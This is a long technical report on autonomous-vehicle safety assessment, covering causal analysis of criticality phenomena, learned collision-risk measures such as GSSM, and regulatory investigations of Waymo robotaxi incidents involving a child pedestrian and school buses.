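The same example shows why Q1 is difficult. The researchers treat one graph as reality and a second, with different causes of rain, as an expert's mistaken model. Heavy rain is equally frequent in both, so a test that compares only the frequencies finds a perfect match. Two stricter tests, which also compare how the variables depend on one another, give values of 0.014 and 0.018, where zero would be a perfect match. Nobody has established how large a value should lead analysts to reject a model. The researchers intend the tests as guidance for experts.

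### Effect sizes from a simulated junction

*Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) applied the method to 900 runs in the simulator Carla. A car drives straight across a three-armed junction at a target speed of 25 to 60 km/h. A cyclist ignores the car's right of way and turns left in front of it, and up to seven parked cars may block the view. The car relies on a front camera and object-recognition software. The metric is required deceleration.

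| Change | Increase in required deceleration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusion to occlusion | 2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Bright light to low light | 0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| Low precipitation to high | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The first row implies averages of about 2.5 m/s² without occlusion and 4.5 m/s² with it. A car can achieve the second value on a dry road, but it is far above the 2.9 m/s² possible on the slippery one. The order of the effects is plausible because parked cars can hide the cyclist completely, whereas low light only makes recognition harder. The slides give no margins of error, and the figures apply only to this simple driving software and an aggressive cyclist.

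Precipitation had no effect in the simulation because Carla does not simulate its consequences. Neurohr noticed this immediately because rain is well known to be dangerous. For a less familiar factor, such as a reflective shop window, an analyst might accept the result and drop the factor from the catalogue.

According to the slides, "real knowledge" cannot come from a simulation. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis* that a simulation contains the causal links its programmers put there, so it cannot confirm that these links exist in traffic. Analysts need real data to check a causal model, and once they have enough of it, simulated data add nothing to the estimate. Comparing simulated with real data is still useful for assessing the simulation, because one that reproduces the real effect of occlusion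 becomes more credible for that type of scenario.

Koopmann and colleagues mention another check that can expose a faulty simulation without road data. A graph often has several valid adjustment sets, and all of them should give the same causal effect. If they do not, the simulation probably fails to follow the graph somewhere.

A real experiment would avoid most of the assumptions behind such calculations, but Koopmann and colleagues point out that researchers may not create black ice on a public road to study its effects. Experiments on a test track are safer, but their results apply to traffic only if the same causes operate in both settings.

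### From causes to safety principles

The purpose of the causal analysis is to find safety principles, which are general rules that reduce the danger from a phenomenon. A causal graph shows where engineers could intervene. They can act on the causes of the phenomenon so that the vehicle encounters it less often, or on its consequences so that it does less harm.

For friction, Koopmann and colleagues suggest that a vehicle should not operate when precipitation reaches 10 millimetres per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. This principle keeps the vehicle off many slippery roads but leaves passengers without transport. Alternatively, the vehicle can slow down to reduce the consequences of low friction. In the stop-line example, a car approaching at 30 km/h on the slippery road has a BTN of 0.30, the same as a car approaching at 50 km/h on the dry one. Other options include warning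 nearby vehicles by radio, fitting better sensors and changing the road.

Koopmann and colleagues prefer principles that address a specific phenomenon to blanket rules such as always keeping 5 metres from other road users. Such a rule lowers the BTN on average but does not help a car that skids alone on an icy bend. It would also require an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles, which is hardly possible in a narrow street.

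An abstract phenomenon such as occlusion may need several principles. If parked vehicles hide a pavement, the car should slow down. If the vehicle ahead hides the road in front of it, the car should leave a larger gap. A single principle for occlusion would suit one of these cases badly.

According to the paper, engineers can use a causal model to prove that a safety principle works. The proof holds only if the model is right, and the project lacked the resources to derive and test any principles this way. Safety principles may, however, be easier to test on real roads than criticality phenomena. Koopmann and colleagues accept experiments in traffic if researchers can reasonably expect them not to increase criticality, although they doubt that everyone affected could give informed consent. For instance, an operator could have a random half of its vehicles pass parked vans at 30 km/h instead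 of the usual 40 and compare how hard the two groups have to brake.

The models also treat one phenomenon at a time, which can hide causes when either one alone would produce the same effect. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of causal questions for testing driving models, includes the question of whether a car would drive differently if a red light turned green. The answer is no if the vehicle ahead is blocking the car anyway. If a van and a hedge both hide a pedestrian, removing only one makes no difference, so each has an effect of zero even though together they block the view. Koopmann and colleagues want to link the models of different phenomena but have not yet done so.

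### Circular evidence

Criticality phenomena are attractive because conflict metrics react late and miss some dangers. However, the analysis still uses these metrics to decide what counts as a phenomenon. In their work on simulation, Neurohr and colleagues define phenomena as factors associated with an increase in "measured criticality", which excludes any danger that no metric registers.

Using a metric that responds late is not in itself circular. Doctors showed that smoking is dangerous by counting cases of lung cancer, which appear decades later. Similarly, required deceleration can be a good measure of the harm done by a parked van, even though it stays at zero until the pedestrian steps out. The van is the early sign, and the metric only has to measure its consequences. Problems arise when the metric misses some of them or responds to something else.

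Friction illustrates both errors. In the earlier example of the broken-down lorry, the required deceleration was the same on both surfaces, so an analyst who relied on it at that moment might discard friction as irrelevant. An analyst who used the BTN would keep friction. But the BTN includes the available deceleration, so at a given speed and distance it must rise when friction falls. This increase follows from the metric's definition and is not independent evidence that slippery roads are dangerous. Analysts need data only to find out how much drivers compensate by slowing down.

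The choice of metric makes the problem worse. According to the project's description of the method, analysts should choose a metric that can reveal the phenomenon's influence. This is sensible, but if analysts choose a metric because it responds to friction, they cannot then count that response as a discovery.

A similar difficulty arises when analysts refine a phenomenon. Neurohr and colleagues propose searching simulations for scenes in which the phenomenon is present but the metric stays low, then narrowing the definition to exclude them. In their example, "occlusion" becomes the occlusion of an object that might cross the car's path. The new definition is more strongly associated with the metric, but a car cannot apply it because its sensors cannot detect an occluded object. Refining a phenomenon to fit a conflict metric can therefore remove the early warning that made it useful. Analysts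 could avoid this by defining the phenomenon only with information available to the vehicle at the time, such as the size of the hidden area and its distance from the lane.

Neurohr and colleagues write in their project summary that conclusions about safety principles may be unsound if the metric behind them is invalid. One of the discussion questions at the end of Neurohr's slides was whether criticality metrics can stand in for the risk of harm and, if so, which ones.

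### Ways out of the circle

Koopmann and colleagues recommend using several metrics, since a phenomenon may affect different aspects of criticality. A second metric would have exposed MerLin's treatment of the stopped car, because COP did not treat the car the same way. But analysts then need a rule for when metrics disagree. The researchers' selection procedure left 15 suitable metrics for friction, including BTN and required deceleration, which give opposite results in the lorry example. If analysts accept a phenomenon when any of 15 independent metrics shows an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a harmless factor has a 54% chance of being accepted. Requiring all 15 to show an effect would exclude friction. Agreement among metrics is also weak evidence if they share a motion model, because they may all miss the same conflicts.

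Validating the metric first is a stronger answer, but a good overall result is not enough. In the crash replay, evasive acceleration outperformed the other metrics tested, yet it has the same value on dry and icy roads, so it would be a poor choice for studying friction. Analysts would have to test whether a metric separates crashes from near misses on slippery roads, then do the same for occlusion, darkness and every other phenomenon they want to assess. Few datasets contain enough crashes of each kind for these tests.

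Using accidents as the outcome removes the need for a criticality metric. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines the effect of a factor, such as a vehicle to the left of the car, as the change it causes in the probability of a collision. The VVM project could apply this definition to its 100,000 runs, since the output contains each road user's position every tenth of a second. The stopped car would then count as a success. Recording the impact speed as well would distinguish a bump at 5 km/h from a serious crash at 30 km/h.

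Collisions on real roads are too rare for most purposes. Based on the GIDAS figures, human drivers have about one injury accident involving occlusion every 5 million kilometres, and a test fleet would need many such accidents to estimate an effect. Accident databases have enough cases, but they lack exposure data and most of the variables in an adjustment set, such as the temperature of the tyres just before the driver braked.

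Studies of sensor problems can count the objects that the perception software misses, an outcome that is frequent and does not depend on a conflict. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) examines how factors such as traffic density affect this number. A missed pedestrian counts even if nobody is on a collision course, so researchers can study glare or dense traffic with ordinary recordings in which people have labelled the objects. The measure does not cover ice, which does not directly affect detection, and it gives a pedestrian 100 metres away the same weight as one at the kerb unless the analyst corrects for distance. To make that correction, the analyst must decide which missed objects are dangerous, which again requires some measure of criticality.

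## Risk measures that learn from the surroundings

Criticality analysis requires a definition and a causal model for every factor it covers. Some researchers avoid this work by training a model on recorded driving to learn how the surroundings affect risk. A learned measure can give the same movements a higher score in the rain. Better formulas alone do not achieve this, and even evasive acceleration, which Cheng and colleagues proposed, does not account for ice.

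### From normal spacing to a risk score

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) introduced the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. They assume that every collision develops from an interaction that was safe at first, and that in a given context a smaller gap always means more risk. GSSM therefore expresses risk as how unusually small the current gap is for its context.

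A neural network receives the context X, which always includes the road users' sizes, speeds and headings, and the direction from one to the other. The context can also include their movements over the past 2.5 seconds, the weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density. The network then estimates the distribution of the spacing that road users usually keep in that context. The researchers assume that this distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the spacing follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They train the network to assign the highest possible probability to the spacings that people actually kept. This requires only recordings of ordinary driving, without crashes or risk labels.

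The present spacing s then gets the score

GSSM(s, X) = log₁₀ [ln 0.5 / ln Pr(S > s | X)],

where Pr(S > s | X) is the share of spacings in that context that are larger than s. The fraction in brackets is the number of observations among which s would have an even chance of being the smallest. If 99.9% of spacings are larger, this number is 693, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 693 times is about 0.5, and the score is 2.8. At 99.99% the score is 3.8. A median spacing scores 0.

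Suppose a car is 7.5 metres behind another, and the network has learned that the median spacing at this speed is 20 metres on a dry road and 25 metres on a wet one, with σ = 0.4 in both cases. The score is 2.0 on the dry road and 2.7 on the wet one. Jiao and colleagues treat scores above 2.52 as dangerous in one analysis, and with that threshold only the driver on the wet road would get a warning.

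The higher score comes entirely from other drivers' habits. If people did not leave more room in the rain, the network would learn the same median for both surfaces and the scores would be equal, even though cars need more distance to brake on the wet road. GSSM therefore reproduces the caution that drivers already show and cannot correct a mistake that most of them make.

### The test on American near-crashes

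For the main test, the researchers used a version of GSSM trained only on lane changes on German motorways and given only the present movements as context. They applied it to 2,591 events (110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes) from SHRP2, the larger of the two American driving studies. For comparison, they used 3,777 safe periods with other road users.

The table's third column gives the average share of safe periods that a metric does not flag at thresholds that catch at least 90% of the dangerous events. The median warning time is for the threshold that best balances precision and recall.

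| Metric | AUPRC | Safe periods left unflagged | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.90 | 73% | 2.6 s |
| Emergency Index | 0.84 | 25% | 2.3 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.82 | 56% | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.82 | 14% | 2.8 s |
| Time Advantage (a predicted PET) | 0.70 | 41% | 1.7 s |

Dangerous events make up 41% of the cases, so random guessing would score an AUPRC of about 0.41. GSSM's advantage is clearest when a system is allowed to miss very few dangerous events. A model of German motorway traffic transfers impressively well to American roads.

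When each metric uses its best threshold, two conventional metrics warn slightly earlier than GSSM. GSSM warns earliest only when the metrics are compared at the same, fairly high level of accuracy. Its main advantage over conventional metrics is therefore fewer errors, and engineers can trade part of this advantage for earlier warnings by lowering the threshold.

The warning times also look longer than they would in a collision. In a near-crash, warning time is measured until the road users are closest to each other, and by then somebody has usually braked or swerved. Braking delays that moment, so part of the 2.6 seconds may be time that the driver gained by reacting.

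### Which events entered the test

The SHRP2 records do not identify the road user with whom the driver nearly collided. Jiao and colleagues therefore identified it by a vote among the metrics. Each metric's vote went to the object with the highest average risk during the dangerous period, provided that the object's risk had been lower beforehand. They included an event in the test if one object received more than a third of the votes and fewer than a third went against it. This left 2,591 of 4,875 events, and only 110 of 282 crashes.

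The vote excludes events that most of the metrics fail to recognise. It may also favour GSSM, because at least eight versions of it were counted alongside the four conventional metrics. The published accuracy therefore applies to conflicts on which most of the methods agreed, and every method would probably do worse on the full set.

The cars had only forward radar, which narrowed the selection further. The researchers excluded collisions with anything behind the car, and no metric could flag an object that the radar had not detected before the dangerous period, which begins at least 4.5 seconds before the impact or closest approach. The test therefore leaves out events such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a van two seconds before impact, the kind for which an early sign such as occlusion would be most valuable.

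Few of the remaining events involve people outside vehicles. The next table shows results for a version of GSSM that also uses the environment and past movements.

| Type of event | Events | Safe periods left unflagged by GSSM | By the best conventional metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 89% | 79% |
| Adjacent lane | 611 | 61% | 33% |
| Crossing or turning | 93 | 53% | 18% |
| Merging | 29 | 72% | 23% |
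| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 31% | 1% |

GSSM helps most where vehicle paths cross or merge, which is where conventional metrics perform worst. Its advantage is smaller in rear-end conflicts, where three of the four conventional metrics have a higher AUPRC. With pedestrians, cyclists and animals, a threshold that catches nearly all dangerous events would still flag most safe encounters. Jiao and colleagues suggest that these road users are less predictable, or that the training data contained too few of them.

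### What weather and lighting add

The version of GSSM behind the main result received no information about the surroundings, so that result cannot show whether such information helps. A separate experiment compared versions trained on the same American recordings. Adding data on weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density generally improved both accuracy and warning time. Adding the movements of the past 2.5 seconds improved both further, warning time more than accuracy.

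This is direct evidence that context can provide earlier warning than present motion alone, but it is limited. Jiao and colleagues show the gains only in a bar chart, without figures, and add all four environmental factors at once, so the separate contribution of a wet road is unknown. More than 80% of the events happened in daylight on dry roads without rain or snow, so bad weather could have little effect on the results. Past movements are also further information about motion, rather than a criticality phenomenon like a parked van or an icy road.

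Jiao and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the scores. In rain and on wet roads, the road surface and the direction from one road user to the other ranked highest, so the network does use the surface information. They warn that these contributions are not causal, so a strong contribution from relative speed to a high score does not mean that driving more slowly would have reduced the danger.

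### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Li and colleagues object that a rare spacing can be safe and a common one hazardous. A car that passes a stationary lorry at walking pace with half a metre to spare may get a high score because few drivers go that close, even though it could stop almost at once. Tailgating on a busy motorway is hazardous but may be too common there to count as unusual.

Their alternative learns from pairs of moments instead of from normal spacing. For each pair, the researchers assert which moment is riskier, and they obtain the pairs in three ways:

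- a later moment before a crash or near-crash is riskier than an earlier one
- a moment from such an event is riskier than one from an uneventful drive
- a recorded moment becomes riskier if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises

A network then assigns each moment o a score R(o), such that the probability of a being riskier than b is

P(a riskier than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

After training on 100-Car, the smaller American study, the network left 97% of safe sequences unflagged, compared with 83% for GSSM. On SHRP2 crashes, which the network had not seen, the share was 86%, compared with 77% for GSSM. The network received no information about weather, lighting or the road surface. A model can therefore improve on GSSM by making better use of motion data, and missing context may not explain most of the errors.

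Unlike GSSM, however, this method needs recorded crashes and near-crashes. It also assumes that risk rises steadily before an impact, which is only roughly true, since a driver may brake and briefly ease the conflict before it gets worse again.

GSSM can fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the published version, without retraining, to simulated accidents from the DeepAccident dataset. The area under its ROC curve was 0.567, where guessing gives 0.5, while several versions of TTC scored between 0.64 and 0.69. Their own measure, FutureRisk, scored 0.793, but it had been trained on other accidents from the same dataset. On a second simulated dataset, which was new to both, the two were almost level at 0.827 and 0.817. Much of FutureRisk's lead on DeepAccident may therefore come from having been trained on that dataset.

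### Keeping a learned score close to a formula

FutureRisk limits how far learning can move the result. It starts with a physical estimate of the time a driver needs:

τ = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a margin for uncertainty.

The network can set the typical value of this safety time only between half and twice the estimate. For a driver who approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h, reacts within one second and can brake at 8 m/s², the estimate is 2.7 seconds without the margin, so the network can set a typical value from 1.4 to 5.5 seconds. A second network estimates when a critical event, such as hard evasive action, is likely to occur, and the method combines the two estimates. A further learned correction, also bounded, adjusts the result.

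Such limits make extreme errors less likely, and an engineer can state them in advance, but they also restrict how far the measure can adapt. On the slippery road from the earlier examples, where the car can brake at only 2.9 m/s², the same driver needs 5.8 seconds, slightly more than the network's upper limit. FutureRisk also does not receive the road surface as an input.

Luo and colleagues designed FutureRisk to compare trajectories after a drive or simulation. It uses the whole recorded encounter, including what happened later, so a car cannot use it as a warning. They leave risk estimation during driving to future work.

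### Combining perceived and physical risk

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, use learning for a different purpose, which is to find dangerous passages in large collections of recordings. They define risk as the product of two terms. The first represents where a driver expects danger:

F(x, y) = a(x) · exp(−y² / (2σ²)),

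where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side of the car's expected path. The height a(x) falls to zero at a look-ahead distance that grows with speed, and the width σ grows with distance and steering angle. A pedestrian straight ahead therefore counts for more than one on the far pavement.

The other term represents how bad a collision would be. It increases with the other vehicle's kinetic energy and the energy of the relative motion, and decreases with distance from the vehicle's outline. The researchers calculate this product for recorded traffic and train a network to predict it from the preceding movements and a map. The network can rank new recordings without repeating the full calculation for every frame.

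On FLUID, a dataset of busy signalised intersections, the new method achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.792. The best of the four comparison measures, a collision-risk model called PODAR, reached 0.726, and time headway reached 0.676. Among the 1,000 passages that the new method ranked highest, 80% were labelled as dangerous. This figure is less impressive because dangerous passages are common in the test. PET, which ranked passages no better than chance, still achieved 58%. For the top 100, simple time headway was slightly more precise than the new method, at 98% compared with 95%.

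Xiong and colleagues also point out that half of their scenarios have a value of zero on a TTC-based scale, while the median of their own measure is 7.4. They interpret this as sensitivity to danger that TTC overlooks, but a positive median is partly built in because the formula includes a basic cost that keeps the risk above zero even at a standstill. One recorded rear-end collision is more informative, since the new measure began to rise about three seconds before impact, while the TTC-based value jumped only just before it. However, a single collision cannot show how often such an early rise would be a false alarm.

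### Listed factors in a Bayesian network

SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) uses the list of factors while the vehicle is driving. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) write in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that their institute, Fraunhofer IESE, developed it because an earlier method ignored road structure, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the way road users interact. Engineers choose the relevant features at design time and connect them in a Bayesian network, a graph that records how the probability of each variable depends on others. On the road, the vehicle enters the features it perceives, and the network estimates the risk of unsafe behaviour.

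An invented example shows how this works before anyone is visible. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 passes by a car on an ordinary street, and once in every 500 beside a school at pick-up time. Suppose also that the car would hit the child in 60% of these cases at 50 km/h and in 10% at 30 km/h. The table gives the expected number of collisions per 100,000 passes.

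| Situation | At 50 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street | 6 | 1 |
| School at pick-up time | 120 | 20 |
| School, with a 30% chance that it is pick-up time | 40 | 7 |

The last row combines the other two according to their probabilities, which is how a Bayesian network handles uncertain information. The result is a reason to slow down even though the car has not detected a child, and an engineer can trace it to particular numbers and challenge them.

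The numbers are hard to obtain. Engineers cannot derive them from the accident records discussed earlier without exposure data, and experts can only guess at many of them. Engineers can also learn parts of the network from data, but then they need recordings of the relevant rare situations. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that a simplified network can be inaccurate if several of its probabilities depend on the same variable. For example, rain affects friction, visibility and how fast people walk, so treating these as independent would give the wrong risk for a wet evening.

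Schneider and colleagues report a proof of concept and an application in logistics, but no warning times or error rates to compare with GSSM's. They still count identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into one criterion among the unsolved problems. *LADRI* (2024) proposes a similar risk monitor that uses machine learning instead of a Bayesian network, so engineers don't have to specify the links, but the links are harder to inspect.

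Learning can also be limited to recognising the factors. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a vision-language model identifies the road surface and visibility from the front-camera image. A formula based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the available friction then sets limits on the car's braking and steering. If a car must be able to stop within 26 metres, including the distance it travels during a one-second delay, it can drive at 50 km/h on a dry road. The limit falls to 35 km/h if the model detects the slippery surface from the earlier examples, whether or not another road user is nearby. The approach depends on the model recognising the surface correctly, but engineers can test this separately from the formula.

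### Learned context or listed factors

GSSM blurs the distinction between metrics and phenomena. It returns a number, as a metric does, but rain or darkness can change that number even when everyone's movements stay the same. It also needs no separate rule for each combination of factors. Jiao and colleagues report that it can score a thousand interactions within 25 milliseconds, whereas most of the ontology queries described earlier ran slower than real time.

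If a network replaces the catalogue, people still have to choose its inputs, and that choice can be incomplete too. GSSM's environmental inputs cover weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density, but not occlusion, schools or pedestrian crossings. The network cannot learn the effect of a parked van that blocks the view if its data doesn't represent the blocked view. In the experiment, people also labelled the weather and road surface afterwards, whereas a car would have to recognise them itself.

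The main limitation of GSSM for early warning is that it needs a detected second road user, because its score depends on the spacing s between the two. At the crossing from the first example, the car could calculate its distance to the parked van, but that distance may be normal. The pedestrian behind the van would not affect the score until the sensors detected them. TTC has the same limitation. SINADRA and *VLM-CASE* can respond earlier because their factors do not have to refer to a visible road user.

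Researchers could adapt the idea behind GSSM by learning normal speeds instead of normal spacings. If careful drivers pass parked vans at 30 km/h, a car passing them at 50 km/h would get a high risk score even on an otherwise empty road. This approach would need data on occlusion, and it would also reproduce drivers' bad habits.

Learned reasons are also harder to use in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A developer can turn "parked vehicles hide the pavement" into a testable requirement to slow down. A developer can tell from a GSSM score of 2.7 that the gap is unusually small, but not which change in behaviour would make it safe. Jiao and colleagues also say that their training provides no formal guarantees when inputs are noisy or missing. Schneider and colleagues argue more generally that engineers cannot prove that a neural network will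 work as intended in every situation, and recommend making other, simpler channels responsible for safety.

Learned measures can still be useful. A high score could make the car ease off the accelerator or increase its distance, while a simpler metric such as required deceleration triggers emergency braking.

Criticality analysis could also use GSSM as its metric. A version that takes weather as an input would make the evidence about rain circular, as the BTN does for friction. The version that takes only motion as an input avoids this problem, but it would miss any danger that does not lead drivers to change how they move.

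## Robotaxi incidents and what regulators ask

A real collision closely resembles the example of the pedestrian behind the van. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out from behind a tall SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's account focuses on how quickly the car braked after detecting her. The US regulator asked whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before then.

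### The collision in Santa Monica

The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures. According to its preliminary findings, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 in the morning. It turned left and drove north with nobody on board, while five vehicles queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. It was daylight and the road was dry. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

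According to local police cited in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty.

Waymo told the regulator that the SUV was double-parked, but the NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, describes a queue of vehicles at a stop sign. Criticality analysts might define the phenomenon more narrowly as "pedestrian behind a parked vehicle", but that definition would not cover a child who steps out from a queue of vehicles.

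### Two descriptions of one event

Waymo published its account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), on 28 January. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation the same day. The table compares Waymo's account with NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026).

| | Waymo | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
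| Starting point | the girl begins to emerge from behind the SUV | the car approaches a school area |
| Main facts | immediate detection, hard braking from about 17 mph to under 6 mph | a school within two blocks, drop-off time, other children, a crossing guard, several double-parked vehicles |
| Standard | a fully attentive human driver, who would have hit her at about 14 mph | "appropriate caution", including adherence to speed limits |

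Waymo describes the conflict, and NHTSA lists circumstances that were present before it began, so the two descriptions do not contradict each other. Most of these circumstances are criticality phenomena, and together they closely resemble the example Westhofen and colleagues used in 2022, a kindergarten at pick-up time.

If Waymo's figures are right, the quick response made the collision much less dangerous for the girl, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the comparison depends on the reference driver, and Waymo does not name the model it used. It may be the one from Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), which presents a peer-reviewed method for modelling when a driver responds to an imminent crash. Slides by Waymo's Victor (2021) describe a reference driver of this kind, who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict.

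Such a driver is a demanding standard for reaction time, since real drivers are sometimes tired or looking at a phone, but provides no standard for choosing a speed. Waymo places the human "in this same situation", which presumably means approaching at 17 mph, whereas a careful parent who knew the street might have driven more slowly. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) treats the collision as part of the debate about whether automated vehicles can match or exceed human safety. In this case, the answer depends on whether the comparison starts before or after the girl appears.

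### How much slower would have been enough

A simple calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. Braking at a constant deceleration over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. From 17 to 6 mph, that amount is 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same point and just as hard would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if its initial speed had been at most

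√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

The same method applies to the human driver. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes only 37% of that braking distance, so the modelled driver must have started to brake later. If both brake at 8 m/s², the delay is about a quarter of a second. The next table keeps this delay and the braking rate the same and changes only the initial speed. The first row repeats Waymo's figures, and the values in the other rows are calculated.

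| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo car hits her at | Attentive human hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | stops in time | 2 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

The car's faster response offsets about 4 mph of extra approach speed, so a human driving at 11 mph does better than the car at 17 mph. Nobody has published how fast people drive on that street at drop-off time, although a roadside camera could measure it in a few mornings.

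The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. On these figures, a car that had kept to 15 mph for another 12 metres would have stopped in time. The NTSB does not give the car's speed inside the slower zone, but accelerating from 15 to 17 mph in the roughly 8 metres before braking takes only about 0.8 m/s², so the car may well have obeyed both limits. Driving at 15 instead of 17 mph adds less than two seconds per 100 metres, which seems a small delay when passing a queue of cars outside a school.

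No threshold for a conflict metric would have helped at 17 mph. Assuming the car braked as hard as it could, its brake threat number was already 289/253, or 1.14, when the brakes took effect, and above 1 braking alone cannot prevent a collision. At 15 mph, the value at the same point would have been 0.89.

The calculation leaves out several things:

- Waymo rounded its figures. If the car was travelling at between 16.5 and 17.5 mph and hit the girl at 5 to 6 mph, the highest safe speed lies between about 15.4 and 16.8 mph.
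- Some time passes between detection and braking. A slower car covers less ground in that time, so the true limit is slightly higher.
- The girl was moving. She came from the car's left and had crossed most of its width when it hit her near the right headlight. A car that arrived a moment later might have missed her without stopping.
- A car that had driven more slowly all the way down the street would have been somewhere else when she ran out.

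The result also depends on knowing afterwards where she appeared. If she had appeared one metre closer, the limit would have been about 13 mph at a deceleration of 8 m/s². The calculation shows that a slightly lower speed would probably have prevented this collision, but it does not establish 15 mph as the right speed beside a queue, because that depends on how often children run out and how close to the car they appear.

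### What one collision can establish

NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and which metrics it uses to assess safety. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone. Accident databases lack such exposure figures, both for school zones and for occlusion. The questions appear in Waymo's reply, which NHTSA published with the answers blacked out.

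Without it, one collision gives almost no information about a rate. If one such event happened in a given number of trips past schools, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in that many trips runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, with the upper limit about 200 times the lower. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because people started counting only after the collision drew their attention to school zones.

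By Waymo's account, the car that hit a child in Santa Monica reacted immediately, on a dry road and well below the speed limit. Even one such collision means developers can no longer assume that fast reactions are enough at that speed beside a queue. They can add the case to a catalogue, reproduce it in simulation and vary the speed, the gap and the child's path. They can't tell from the collision alone whether the software accounted for the school when it set the speed at 17 mph, but they could find out from the car's logs.

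As of early December 2026, neither NTSB nor NHTSA had announced a conclusion about whether the car was cautious enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. A Reuters report of 9 November 2026, republished as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

### School buses: acting before a collision

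In a second set of cases, the authorities acted without waiting for a collision. American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing and the bus may hide them. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo vehicles behave around such buses on 17 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), media reports of a violation prompted the investigation.

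Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its software contains features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, when a Waymo car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

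The software had therefore responded correctly to the bus at first, but then a different rule took priority. A list of phenomena would not have prevented this, because the software had recognised the bus. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

Austin ISD (2025), the school district of Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software.

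That explanation does not account for an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car had asked for help at the right moment, but the error came from remote assistance, Koopman's "unlikely hero".

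On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency keeps the totals confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

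The word "majority" is hard to interpret without the totals. The first known incident came eight weeks before the update was complete, and roughly 38 school weeks passed between the update and the query. If the weekly rate had stayed constant, about 83% of the incidents would have happened after the update. A true share of 51% would mean the rate fell by almost four fifths, while a share of 90% would mean it nearly doubled. Either way, some cars continued to pass buses illegally after an update meant to stop this, which is reason enough to look for the causes.

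Official documents support the view that the regulators acted on a precursor. Waymo stated in its recall report that no collisions related to the defect had occurred, and the NTSB confirms that there was no crash on 12 January. NHTSA's description of the recall query mentions no collision, though it does not explicitly rule one out for the later incidents. Some events came close to being conflicts. Claims Journal reports that one car in Austin stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

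Waymo also noted in the recall report that its cars' pedestrian-detection sensors remained fully functional while the cars passed the buses. This is reassuring only if a late reaction is enough to protect a child who appears from behind the bus, and a late reaction was not enough in Santa Monica, even at 17 mph.

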